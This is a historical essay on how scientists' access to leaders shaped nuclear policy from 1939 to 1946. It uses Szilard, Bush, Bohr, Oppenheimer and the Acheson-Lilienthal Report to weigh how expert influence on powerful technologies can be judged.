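# Experts with access to leaders: what historical cases show about their influence on the governance of powerful technologies

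## What expert access means and how its influence can be judged

Governments often must make decisions about a technology that few of their officials understand. Since the Second World War they have taken advice from physicists on nuclear weapons, from chemists on the ozone layer and, more recently, from computer scientists on artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these experts spoke to presidents in private, while others went to the newspapers or lobbied legislators. Historians and political scientists disagree about how much credit the experts deserve for the policies that followed.

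Experts of comparable knowledge and fame have had very different effects. In 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed a research institute in Washington, asked President Franklin Roosevelt to create a wartime research organisation and, by his own recollection, had approval in under ten minutes. In 1945 Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, tried to see President Harry Truman about the use of the atomic bomb. He got no further than James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who disliked Szilard's wish to take part in policymaking. *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (Zachary Lerangis, Palladium, 2021) tells both stories. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, did meet Truman, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the meeting went so badly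 that Truman kept him at a distance afterwards.

### Terms

Access is the ability to make a case to a decision-maker or their close staff and be heard. Bush had it through Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, who prepared the president for the idea before bringing Bush in. The definition includes being heard because a meeting alone can leave an expert worse off, as Oppenheimer's did.

A trusted adviser is an expert whom a decision-maker consults repeatedly and believes to be competent, discreet and loyal. Roosevelt trusted Bush enough to name him to the small group he meant to consult about the use of the bomb, alongside the vice-president, the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff. A trusted adviser can still be wrong. General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the bomb project, convinced Truman in early 1946 that the American monopoly would last a long time. Scientists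 whom Truman trusted less had forecast a Soviet bomb within a few years, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that this forecast was closer to the truth.

Problem-specific knowledge is technical knowledge that answers a question the government must settle. An example is a way to tell which nuclear activities an inspector must watch, because negotiators cannot write a treaty without one. General knowledge, such as how a uranium nucleus splits, does not qualify. In 1946, as a consultant to the State Department, Oppenheimer proposed "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant mixing in another isotope so that the fuel would still produce power but would not explode. This would have let diplomats leave civilian reactors to individual countries and reserve the dangerous work for an international authority. Denaturing did not work as hoped, which shows that problem-specific knowledge can be what a government wants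 and still be wrong.

Political scientists have a related idea that Valin and Huitema call "transcoding", which means adapting a technical solution to what is politically feasible. Landry Signé, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, describes it in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026), a review of research on how proposals become policy. Valin and Huitema's example is European Union water policy, where experts went back and forth between what should be done and how a government could get it through.

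An insider advises through an official post or a private channel, and an outsider works through the press, the public or the legislature. Bush was an insider, while the thirty or so atomic scientists who came to Washington in late 1945 and gave interviews and speeches were outsiders. The distinction is not always clear, and Lerangis calls Szilard "half-outsider, half-insider". Ideas also move between the two groups more easily than people do. Oppenheimer, for example, brought many of the scientists' movement's proposals into the State Department's plan.

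### The stages at which an expert can matter

An expert may put a question on the agenda, shape the options, influence the decision, or affect how officials carry it out. An expert who succeeds at one stage may not succeed at the next. Much of the research that Signé reviews starts from a model published in 1984 by the political scientist John Kingdon, in which three things develop separately: the recognition of a problem, the working out of proposals, and political conditions such as elections and public mood. An issue moves onto the agenda when all three briefly come together, in what Kingdon called a policy window. Academics and analysts work mostly on the proposals, largely out of public sight.

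Later scholars pointed out that many issues reach the agenda and go no further. According to Signé, Howlett and colleagues observe that participation is broad while an agenda is forming, narrows to people with formal authority when the decision is made, and widens again during implementation. Outside experts therefore have the least access at the decision stage, which they care about most.

The early nuclear period has examples at every stage. A letter that Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed put fission on Roosevelt's agenda in 1939, but the committee his administration then set up authorised only $6,000 for research. In 1946 Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants shaped the options for nuclear diplomacy. Truman then handed the matter to the financier Bernard Baruch, who changed their plan. The scientists could not respond effectively because, as Zaidi and Dafoe put it, they "were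 not part of the inner circle". Later in the decade scientists regained influence in a more practical role, developing technologies for monitoring nuclear activity.

Some experts also influence policy by controlling who else takes part. Johannesson and Qvist, whose work Signé summarises, found that people promoting a policy may restrict participation to neutralise opponents, or limit scrutiny of the controversial parts. Groves similarly used secrecy to win arguments, pointing out that his critics lacked the classified facts, and he tried to fill the State Department's 1946 panel with his own technical advisers. Judging experts' influence only by how persuasive their cases were would miss this control over participation.

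### Two readings of the early nuclear period

Between 1944 and 1946, many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb argued for international control, in which an international body, instead of national governments, has authority over a technology's dangerous uses. They did not achieve it, and two pairs of authors have drawn opposing lessons from their efforts.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that technical experts have significant power to shape proposals and policy, but that this power "depends on their political sophistication". Their best evidence is the State Department's plan of March 1946, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Most of the people responsible for it knew little or nothing about atomic energy. Oppenheimer taught them the physics and then wrote much of the text. But Zaidi and Dafoe also record that politicians and diplomats often dismissed scientists as naive or as security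 risks, and that events often overtook the scientists. They advise experts to study the politics and find allies, which may do more good than a little extra research.

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, who studied Szilard, Niels Bohr and their colleagues, are much more pessimistic. They argue that prestige, access, relevant expertise and good arguments are not enough, since scientists who had all four were still ignored. In their view, only the person who makes a decision can reliably affect it. They grant that advisers have a better chance if they understand how leaders reach decisions, and think they have almost none if they don't. But even a skilled adviser depends on someone else's judgement, which can be capricious.

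Both papers hold that political understanding helps, but they disagree about how far it can take someone who lacks formal power. Much of the disagreement depends on the word "reliably", since an adviser who succeeds one time in three is unreliable but may still change history. Lerangis's own comparison of Bush with Szilard gives some support to Zaidi and Dafoe, because he credits Bush's success partly to a better grasp of how the state worked. He also mentions Bush's social position and well-organised colleagues, and adds that Bush asked for less. Bush wanted to run the development of weapons and generally left policy to generals and statesmen, while Szilard wanted a say in both. Leaders may accept advice more readily when the adviser does not seem to want their job.

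A third view, between these two, is that influence requires both problem-specific knowledge and the trust of someone who can decide. On this view, Szilard failed because he lacked trust, and a trusted friend of the president with no technical answer would also have failed. This claim is stronger than "political skill helps" and easier to refute. An expert who influenced a government without the trust of anyone in it would count against it, as would one who had both trust and a workable answer but no influence.

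### How to infer influence

Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, define influence in a way that also applies well to individual experts. They hold that a non-governmental organisation (NGO) has exerted influence when it intentionally transmits information that alters negotiators' behaviour. Access and hard work alone do not meet that standard. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, who study environmental NGOs and climate agreements, complain that researchers have often confused influence with access, activities or resources.

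An obvious first step in judging an expert's influence is to compare what the decision-maker wanted before and after the advice. Haas (1992) describes this comparison in his *Introduction* to a collection of studies on "epistemic communities" (networks of recognised experts who share causal beliefs, values, tests of validity and a policy aim). He also describes comparing countries where such experts were active with countries where they were not.

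The before-and-after comparison can be difficult to make, as Bohr's 1944 meeting with Roosevelt shows. Bohr urged an early approach to the Soviet Union about the bomb. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that Bohr convinced the president. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Bohr only believed he had, and that his main effect was to make Roosevelt wonder whether he was a security risk. Zaidi and Dafoe's account is more convincing. Roosevelt was known for avoiding disagreement face to face and raising his objections later with confidants, and the secret agreement he reached with Winston Churchill the following month went against Bohr's advice. The agreements a leader signs are better evidence of an expert's influence than what the leader tells the expert in person.

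Documents can also show where an idea came from. If a technical idea appears in an expert's notes, then in a committee's draft, and then in the final text, the expert very probably put it there. Political scientists call this method process tracing. It works well for Oppenheimer and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, since nobody else in the group could have supplied the physics. It shows that the committee needed a physicist, but the documents alone cannot establish whether it needed Oppenheimer in particular.

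Judging influence also means asking what would have happened without the advice. In 1941 the American bomb project suddenly accelerated. Ord gives much of the credit to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, who flew to the United States and found that the head of the American effort had filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. According to Palladium's account, Bush had already disregarded an unofficial version of that report, and went to Roosevelt only when the British sent it through official channels. If so, Oliphant's intervention may have mattered less than Ord supposes. Ord still makes a good general case that individuals shifted the timetable, in places by a year or more, and he can compare five countries that attempted the same task. He accepts that nobody can know for sure what would have happened had those individuals acted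 differently.

A failed policy can also make its advisers look worse or less influential than they were. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure of international control was "overdetermined" because mistrust and conflicting interests between the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have caused it whatever the scientists did. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the scientists advised badly or that nobody listened to them. Since the whole episode is a single observation, Zaidi and Dafoe recommend studying particular moments within it to see how leaders took in information and formed their beliefs.

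### Three rival explanations

When a policy does follow an expert's advice, it may have another cause. For example, the leader may already have agreed. Leaders tend to see people whose views they like, so access and agreement will often occur together even if the adviser changes nothing. Bush's ten minutes with Roosevelt may be an example, since Hopkins had already won the president over. The best safeguard against overstating an adviser's influence is a record of what the leader thought beforehand. Haas expects experts to have more effect when decision-makers face an issue for the first time and hold no strong views on it, which suggests that those cases deserve the closest study.

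A leader may have acted because of public pressure rather than an expert's private advice. Zaidi and Dafoe find that domestic pressure, which scientists had helped to create, forced Truman to commit the United States to the principle of international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. In such cases, expertise mattered through public pressure rather than private access, and the credit belongs to the outsiders. The public's influence also has limits. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that American policymakers' attention to AI followed public attention on social media when people discussed its economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics.

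Or the policy may have served state or commercial interests that would have prevailed anyway. Byrnes set up the 1946 committee partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic diplomacy, so Oppenheimer owed his opportunity in part to a dispute over who would control it. Haas is generally optimistic about experts, but he accepts that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far governments act on their advice.

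Commercial interests also create a risk of capture, where public policy comes to serve the industry or institution that supplies the advice. Tallberg et al. (2018) describe international organisations and NGOs as trading access for useful information. The NGOs have a reason to supply information that favours their own cause, and officials can screen them only imperfectly. The same reasoning applies to companies. Khanal and colleagues, also in Signé's review, call large technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can define the problem, offer the solution and pay for the lobbying. Claims that an expert had influence are most credible when the government followed advice that badly hurt a powerful interest.

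### Memoirs and famous successes

Much of the evidence about private advice comes from the people who gave it. They have reasons to overstate their part, and even an honest adviser sees only one of the many conversations a leader has on a subject. The story of Bush's ten minutes comes from his own recollection. If Bohr had written up his talk with Roosevelt that evening, he would have recorded a success in good faith. Leaders' recollections need the same care, since a president may prefer to remember a decision as his own.

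The choice of cases is another source of error. People retell the occasions when a scientist changed history and forget the many memoranda that went unread. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Power of the Individual* presents Szilard as an inspiring example of how much one determined person can do in public policy, while Burja and Lerangis use him to show how little, each picking the episodes that fit. Academic research has a similar problem. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most of it has focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. A study of one successful group cannot show what set it apart from groups that failed, so researchers also need to study failures, including those of experts who were well connected and right.

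## Scientists and wartime leaders, 1939 to 1945

The American Institute of Physics dates the discovery of nuclear fission to December 1938, when the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and seemed to obtain much lighter elements. The uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing energy. If each split also released neutrons, they could split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard and Walter Zinn detected such neutrons at Columbia University on 3 March 1939. A slow chain reaction would produce power, and a fast one in a large enough piece of the rare isotope uranium-235 would produce an explosion equal to thousands of tons of TNT. In 1939 nobody knew how large the piece had to be, or whether anyone could separate that much uranium-235 in time for a war.

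### Einstein's letter

Szilard had no way to reach a president, and at first he did not try. In July 1939 he worried that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and he thought of Albert Einstein because Einstein knew the Belgian queen. Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* describe how the plan changed. Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian physicist, wanted to give the State Department a chance to object before anyone wrote to a foreign government. Szilard then consulted an émigré economist, who sent him to Alexander Sachs, an adviser to the Lehman Corporation and a friend of Roosevelt. Sachs thought it useless to approach any department and offered to carry a letter from Einstein to the president. Szilard did not know how many words a president would read, so he drafted a short letter and a long one, and Einstein signed the long one.

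Sachs was probably right about the departments. In the spring, Enrico Fermi, an Italian Nobel laureate at Columbia, had explained the possibilities to a navy committee. Afterwards, a navy adviser telephoned an acquaintance to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist. In July, the same adviser told Szilard that the navy could hardly fund such research.

The letter was dated 2 August, but Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Sachs read aloud from his own cover letter and summarised Einstein's main points. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about finding the money, but he changed his mind over breakfast the next morning. On 21 October, a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, met with Szilard, Wigner and Edward Teller.

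Szilard himself suggested the $6,000 that the committee granted, so the small sum was not a snub. He and his friends had planned to ask only for the government's blessing, which would help them raise private funds. When the army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked what they needed, Szilard named $2,000 for graphite and perhaps $6,000 once further experiments followed. Adamson replied that it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Wigner politely suggested that, if so, Congress might cut the army's budget, and Adamson gave way.

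The delay that followed did more harm than the small sum. Szilard heard nothing until February 1940, and by his account nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the following spring. He revived the matter only by sending a paper on reactor design to the *Physical Review* and having Einstein warn that it would appear unless the government took an interest. In June 1940 Briggs convened a technical group that included Szilard and Fermi, and began the meeting by saying he would dissolve the group when it ended. He explained that if the research failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent money on the advice of recent immigrants. Szilard was a Jewish refugee who lived in terror of the Germans, but that August an army intelligence officer called him "very pro-German" and advised against employing him on secret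 work, in a report quoted in The New York Review of Books.

Szilard therefore had real access to the president, but only through Sachs and only on two mornings. The officials who had to carry out the president's wish neither knew nor trusted Szilard, and he could not yet tell them much that they could use. The week before the committee met, he asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him graphite. When its research director asked what practical use a chain reaction would have, Szilard answered that it was too early to say.

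### Bush and the British report

Frederic Delano, Roosevelt's uncle and a trustee of the institution Vannevar Bush headed, helped Bush get a meeting with the president (Xconomy, *Milestones of Innovation 8*, 2015). Before the meeting, Bush won over Harry Hopkins and cleared his plan with the armed forces and the government's science agencies (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). By the time he met Roosevelt on 12 June 1940, nobody important was left to object. He brought a single page with four short paragraphs.

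The page proposed an organisation, so Roosevelt could approve it with a signature and did not have to judge any question of physics. France was about to fall, which made the case for preparing American science for war much easier to make than it had been the previous October. The new National Defense Research Committee could start research without waiting for the army or navy to ask, and it took over Briggs's uranium committee. In a passage from his memoirs quoted by the Department of Energy, Bush admitted that his critics were right to call the whole thing an "end run" around established channels.

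The change further reduced Szilard's standing but helped his research. Bush kept foreign-born scientists off the uranium committee, in deference to the army and navy. The new organisation gave Columbia $40,000 to develop the reactor that Fermi and Szilard had proposed, over six times what Briggs's committee had given. From November 1940 it also paid Szilard a salary.

The case for a bomb came from Britain and also began with refugees. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, at the University of Birmingham, worked out that a bomb of pure uranium-235 might be small enough to carry. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, calls their paper the first technical description of nuclear weapons to reach high-level officials on either side of the Atlantic. Frisch and Peierls had no friend close to the prime minister. Their paper went to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee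 on the science of air warfare. A new body codenamed the MAUD Committee then spent over a year checking and extending it.

The MAUD Committee's report (1941) provided problem-specific knowledge of a kind that nobody had offered Roosevelt in 1939. It estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant making enough for three bombs a month would cost around £5 million, and that Britain could have enough uranium-235 for one bomb before the start of 1944. It described how to set off the bomb by firing two pieces together in a kind of double gun, and confirmed that a modern bomber could lift it. The committee wrote that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief", and that the scheme's main weakness was that nobody could test the principle on a small scale.

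The Department of Energy's account, *The MAUD Report*, attributes the wartime report's influence partly to its plans for production and partly to the respect that Bush, his deputy James Conant and Roosevelt had for the scientists who wrote it. According to the same account, Bush received a draft in July 1941 and soon strengthened his uranium committee and commissioned a new review, with instructions to check the critical mass. This qualifies the story that he ignored the report until it came through official channels. He went to the president on 9 October without waiting for the reviewers to finish.

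According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible but to stop short of production until he had further authority, which was a more limited approval than people often suppose. The review, completed in November, estimated that separating the uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Bush forwarded it on 27 November, and Roosevelt returned it on 19 January 1942, after Pearl Harbor, with a handwritten "OK" and the advice to keep it in a safe. In March he wrote to Bush that time was "very much of the essence" (Roosevelt (1942), in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*). Spending rose from half a million dollars under Bush's first committee to $2.2 billion under the army.

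Bush had an office, allies and, by late 1941, a technical assessment with cost estimates, while Szilard had a well-founded worry and a letter signed by his friend Einstein. The contrast supports the idea that influence takes both trust and adapted knowledge, but their circumstances differed. When Sachs went to the White House, the United States was at peace and the physics was unsettled, so even Bush might have got little more from Roosevelt. Historians also disagree about how much the Einstein letter contributed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls it vital, but the British work that persuaded Bush owed nothing to it. The letter probably led to some graphite measurements and a committee that Bush later took over.

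### Bohr's proposal

Roosevelt wanted to build a bomb once he believed it was possible. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked him for something much harder. Bohr had escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the project had advanced. Oppenheimer later explained Bohr's thinking in lectures that The New York Review of Books published in shortened form.

Bohr expected the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and the bomb to become easier for other countries to build over time. He foresaw an arms race with much larger weapons, since he already knew that thermonuclear reactions might increase their power. He thought governments could prevent the race only by controlling atomic energy together, which would fail unless each could see what the others were doing. Bohr knew this demanded a great deal of openness from Stalin, but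 he thought the Soviet government might accept it if its allies raised the matter early, while they were still fighting a common enemy and before they had a finished weapon. In a memorandum of March 1945, he warned that a later approach might look like coercion, which no great nation would submit to.

Bohr had a second reason to begin early. The powers could judge one another's sincerity only by discussing what each would concede. He therefore wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to talk to Stalin about the future. Public disclosure would follow if the two sides reached an understanding and the bomb worked.

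Bohr had excellent contacts in London and Washington. Sir John Anderson, the chancellor of the exchequer and the minister in charge of the British project, became a friend and supporter. In Washington, Bohr won the support of Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt. Frankfurter spoke to the president early in 1944 and returned with encouragement for Bohr to take to London. Anderson had already tried and failed to interest Churchill in a wider discussion.

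Churchill met Bohr in May 1944. Lord Cherwell, the prime minister's scientific adviser, had not prepared him for the meeting. The two Englishmen bickered, and Bohr, who was poor at that kind of argument, hardly spoke. A few days later, Bohr tried to repair the damage in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944). He compared physicists with alchemists, praised Anglo-American friendship and insisted that responsibility rested "with the statesmen alone". In one long, tentative sentence, he alluded to future competition over the weapon and the problem of controlling it. He did not mention the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer knew of no reply to the letter.

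Bohr sent Roosevelt a memorandum through Frankfurter before they met in late August, and he left the meeting greatly encouraged. He then sent a note suggesting that scientists who knew and trusted one another might help with the preliminary work. Oppenheimer suspected that this note did harm. Von Hippel (2024) reports in *Not just Oppenheimer* that the idea of contacts between Western and Soviet scientists particularly angered Churchill, who told Cherwell that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

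Churchill and Roosevelt settled the matter at Hyde Park, the president's home, on 18 or 19 September. They rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" with a view to international control, and added in the same clause that the allies might use the bomb against Japan after careful consideration. They agreed in the second clause to continue their countries' collaboration after the war. In the third, they ordered inquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians" (Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*). Oppenheimer pointed out that the first clause rejected something Bohr had never proposed.

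A record made a few days later suggests that Bohr's proposal had been badly distorted as it was passed on. On 22 September Roosevelt called in Bush, with Cherwell present, and asked whether anyone trusted Bohr and how Frankfurter had come to know about the project. Both advisers vouched for Bohr. But in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) summarised Bohr's proposal as immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by British and American control of the bomb. The last of these is close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted.

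### Whether a better messenger would have succeeded

Bush is a useful test case because he had Roosevelt's trust and had independently reached a view close to Bohr's. He feared that an Anglo-American atomic monopoly would push the Soviet Union to develop the bomb in secret and perhaps lead to a clash twenty years later, and he thought an international agreement was at least worth exploring. He told Roosevelt none of this when they met on 22 September, because Cherwell was present and Bush did not want to disagree with the president's policy in front of a British official. He said only that he hoped Soviet scientists would share in open publication after the war.

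The awkwardness of the meeting was not his only reason. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), written the next day, he noted that he and Conant advised on technical matters and the wartime handling of the project, and were "not the normal advisers of the President" on international relations. He decided to urge the normal advisers to speak up. Two days later he spoke to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who was sympathetic but doubted that anyone could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough, according to a second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). Roosevelt also did not share the Hyde Park agreement he had signed. After his death, American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. They sent a photograph of it with Churchill's covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

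A leader may therefore trust an adviser on one subject but not on another. Roosevelt relied on Bush to develop weapons, and Bush kept that confidence partly by staying out of diplomacy. An adviser in Bush's position could have given Roosevelt an accurate account of Bohr's argument, which nobody did, but it is doubtful that Roosevelt would have acted on it against Churchill's wishes.

Bohr's advice was also incomplete. He argued well for an early approach but left open what an emissary should offer Stalin, how inspectors would detect a hidden plant and what to do if Stalin refused. He regarded these as matters for statesmen, yet no statesman had the technical knowledge to settle them, and American officials had no worked-out plan until Oppenheimer helped to write one in 1946. An earlier plan would have given Roosevelt something to examine, but it would have done little to persuade Churchill,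 who wanted to keep the bomb in British and American hands. Von Hippel notes that Stalin had started his own programme in 1943 on the strength of intelligence about the Anglo-American one. None of them knew this, and news of the Anglo-American project would have surprised Stalin less than either side of the argument assumed.

### The last attempts, spring and summer of 1945

By early 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and Szilard, now at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, began trying to prevent the bomb's use on Japan and an arms race afterward. As in 1939, he turned to Einstein, who gave him a letter of introduction to Roosevelt (Einstein (1945), in *Einstein's Second Letter to President Roosevelt*). Roosevelt died in April before seeing him. According to Palladium, Szilard then got a White House appointment through old associates of the new president, Truman, in Kansas City.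 Truman's staff sent him to James Byrnes in South Carolina.

Szilard had reached Byrnes, whom Truman would soon make secretary of state, so lack of access does not explain his failure. Szilard argued against using the bomb, warned of an arms race and proposed that a group of scientists advise the cabinet directly. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Byrnes recalled that Szilard's "general demeanor" had made a poor impression, and he refused to pass Szilard's memorandum to Truman. A more tactful visitor might have had a longer hearing, but Byrnes opposed talking to the Soviet Union about the bomb, and he continued to oppose it when Stimson, who had far more standing than any physicist, favoured it.

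Szilard's colleagues in Chicago tried a more formal route. James Franck, a German refugee who had worked on poison gas in the First World War, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Their report, finished on 11 June, claimed no authority on national or international policy in its preamble but went on to make a political argument (*The "Franck Report"* (1945)). If the United States secretly prepared the bomb and suddenly released it on Japan, they argued, other countries would not believe its later proposals to abolish such weapons, and the loss of confidence might outweigh the American lives saved. They added that an arms race would be especially dangerous for a country whose people and industry were concentrated in a few cities. They recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island (reproduced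 in Arms Control Wonk (2011)). They also asked the government to treat the matter as "long-range national policy rather than military expediency" (quoted in Vaynman (2005)).

Franck took the report to Washington the next day, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. The report reached the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy and which included Bush and Conant. The committee asked its Scientific Panel, made up of the physicists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, whether a demonstration could induce Japan to surrender. They answered that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

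The panel had better access, and it answered the question officials had asked. Von Hippel objects that this question was too narrow because it left out what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack, which was the main point of the Franck Report. The objection is fair, but Franck's group had not shown that a demonstration would end the war, and officials planning an invasion of Japan needed to know whether it would. If Franck had met with Stimson, he might have got the Soviet question onto the agenda, but four eminent physicists, all trusted insiders, would still have disagreed with him about Japan.

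Oppenheimer said in his lectures that the four, who advocated bombing, also recommended talking to the allies about the future before a firm decision to use the bomb, and that on 21 June the Interim Committee agreed to raise the matter with Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July. A weakened version of Bohr's proposal had thus passed through official channels with the support of trusted scientists. At Potsdam Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and remarked that the United States had a powerful new weapon. By Truman's account, Stalin wished him luck with it. Truman did not mention international control, and the insiders' advice had no more effect in the end than Bohr's.

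Szilard's last attempt was a petition in July. He had softened it over several drafts, and the final text asked Truman not to attack Japan at least until the government had published its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. Between 65 and 150 people signed the different versions in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it, arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to apply that kind of pressure. General Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, and it passed from Compton to Groves's deputy to Groves, who held on to it. He sent it to Stimson's office in August, while Stimson was in Europe, and an assistant filed it as secret. Truman never saw it. If he had, he would have had to weigh a moral appeal from people he did not know against the recommendation of his own experts.

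### Snow's warning about the single adviser

Cherwell, who sat in on Churchill's unhappy meeting with Bohr, became the central example in the best-known argument against relying on one trusted scientist. C. P. Snow made that argument in lectures at Harvard, which he published in 1961 as *Science and Government*. Snow was a British novelist who had trained as a physicist and recruited scientists for the wartime government.

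Snow described a feud between Tizard and Frederick Lindemann, the Oxford physicist who later became Lord Cherwell. In 1935 Tizard took charge of an Air Ministry committee that backed the development of radar. Lindemann joined at Churchill's urging, pressed for rival devices such as infrared detectors and aerial mines, and quarrelled with the other members until two resigned and the ministry re-formed the committee without him. Tizard lost his influence when Churchill became prime minister. In 1942 Cherwell gave Churchill an estimate of how many German homes British bombers could destroy in about eighteen months. Tizard calculated that the estimate was five times too high, and the physicist Patrick Blackett, working separately, calculated that it was six times too high. Neither man could change the policy. According to Snow, a survey after the war found that the estimate had been ten times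 too high.

Snow criticized the post as well as the man who held it. He thought it would be dangerous in anyone's hands, even Tizard's, because a leader without scientific training cannot tell when his only scientist is wrong, and colleagues who can tell have no way to reach the leader. Snow wanted scientists spread through every level of government, where they could check one another.

Lindemann's defenders, including his former pupil R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry, disputed much of this. They said Lindemann had supported radar and wanted other defences developed alongside it. The dates weaken Snow's account of the bombing policy. The Air Staff ordered attacks on German cities in February 1942, about six weeks before Cherwell wrote his minute, so the minute supported an existing policy. Tizard disputed the minute's arithmetic but did not oppose bombing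 in principle.

Tizard could be wrong too. In June 1940 he doubted Jones's evidence that the Germans were steering their bombers along radio beams. Lindemann took it to Churchill, and the British learned to jam the beams. Tizard also thought it very unlikely that anyone would build an atomic bomb in time for the war, while Cherwell advised Churchill in August 1941 to go ahead with one. A committee that gave Tizard the last word would have done worse on both questions. These cases weaken Snow's portrait of the two men more than his general claim, because Churchill was no better able to judge Cherwell's correct advice about the beams than his mistaken advice about the houses.

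Bohr's case fits Snow's account less well. Churchill heard about Bohr's ideas from Anderson as well as Cherwell. Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, supported at least discussing them with Roosevelt. Cherwell vouched for Bohr at the White House within days of the Hyde Park agreement. The suspicion of Bohr eventually lifted, but he never regained his access to Roosevelt, and Churchill did not change his mind.

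## The plan for international control of atomic energy, 1945 to 1946

After Hiroshima, governments began to discuss publicly the question of international control, which Bohr had raised in private in 1944. On 15 November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep atomic weapons to itself, and they called for a United Nations commission on international control. The Soviet government agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946. The American government now had to send a representative to the commission with a detailed plan, but it had no such plan. In November Bush had drafted a short scheme in which countries would first share basic science and then admit UN inspectors, and the United States would finally convert its bombs to peaceful uses. That month he complained to Stimson that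 he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized" (quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe).

Byrnes, by now secretary of state, gave the job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. They appointed five consultants, who worked on the problem almost full time for seven weeks. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the group. Oppenheimer was the only physicist, but Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto had been the bomb project's general chemical adviser, and Harry Winne of General Electric had also taken part in the project. Lilienthal and Chester Barnard, the president of a telephone company, were laymen.

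### Why inspection would fail

The consultants started with the idea of inspection, as almost everyone did. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, gives their reasons for abandoning it.

A country that wants atomic power must mine and refine uranium, then either separate out the uranium-235 or run a reactor that turns some of the uranium into plutonium, an artificial element that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. A country that wants bombs takes the same steps, in nearly the same plants, until near the end. If a treaty allows the plants but forbids the bombs, an inspector who finds a working plant cannot tell from that alone whether the country is breaking the treaty. He has to establish what the plant's owners intend to do with the product.

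Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards, because no single checkpoint would be reliable enough. They would need to know the work as well as the operators did, since they could not search intelligently for a factory if they had never heard of its operating principle. The consultants cited an estimate that one plant that separated uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a job, and compared the likely recruits to the Prohibition squads. They also thought that the system would increase the suspicion it was meant to reduce, and that a government that feared its neighbour was cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

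The consultants drew much of their technical case from the reports of a committee of Manhattan Project specialists led by the engineer Manson Benedict. The consultants themselves added the insight that the problem was what the treaty would permit, and that more or cleverer inspectors would not solve it.

### International ownership

They then looked for a point at which the problem became small enough to manage, and found it in the supply of uranium. Uranium was the only substance found in nature in significant quantities that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could help to make explosive material, but only in combination with a fair amount of uranium. Rich deposits of both seemed to occur only under special geological conditions. Whoever controlled the uranium therefore also controlled the later steps that depended on it.

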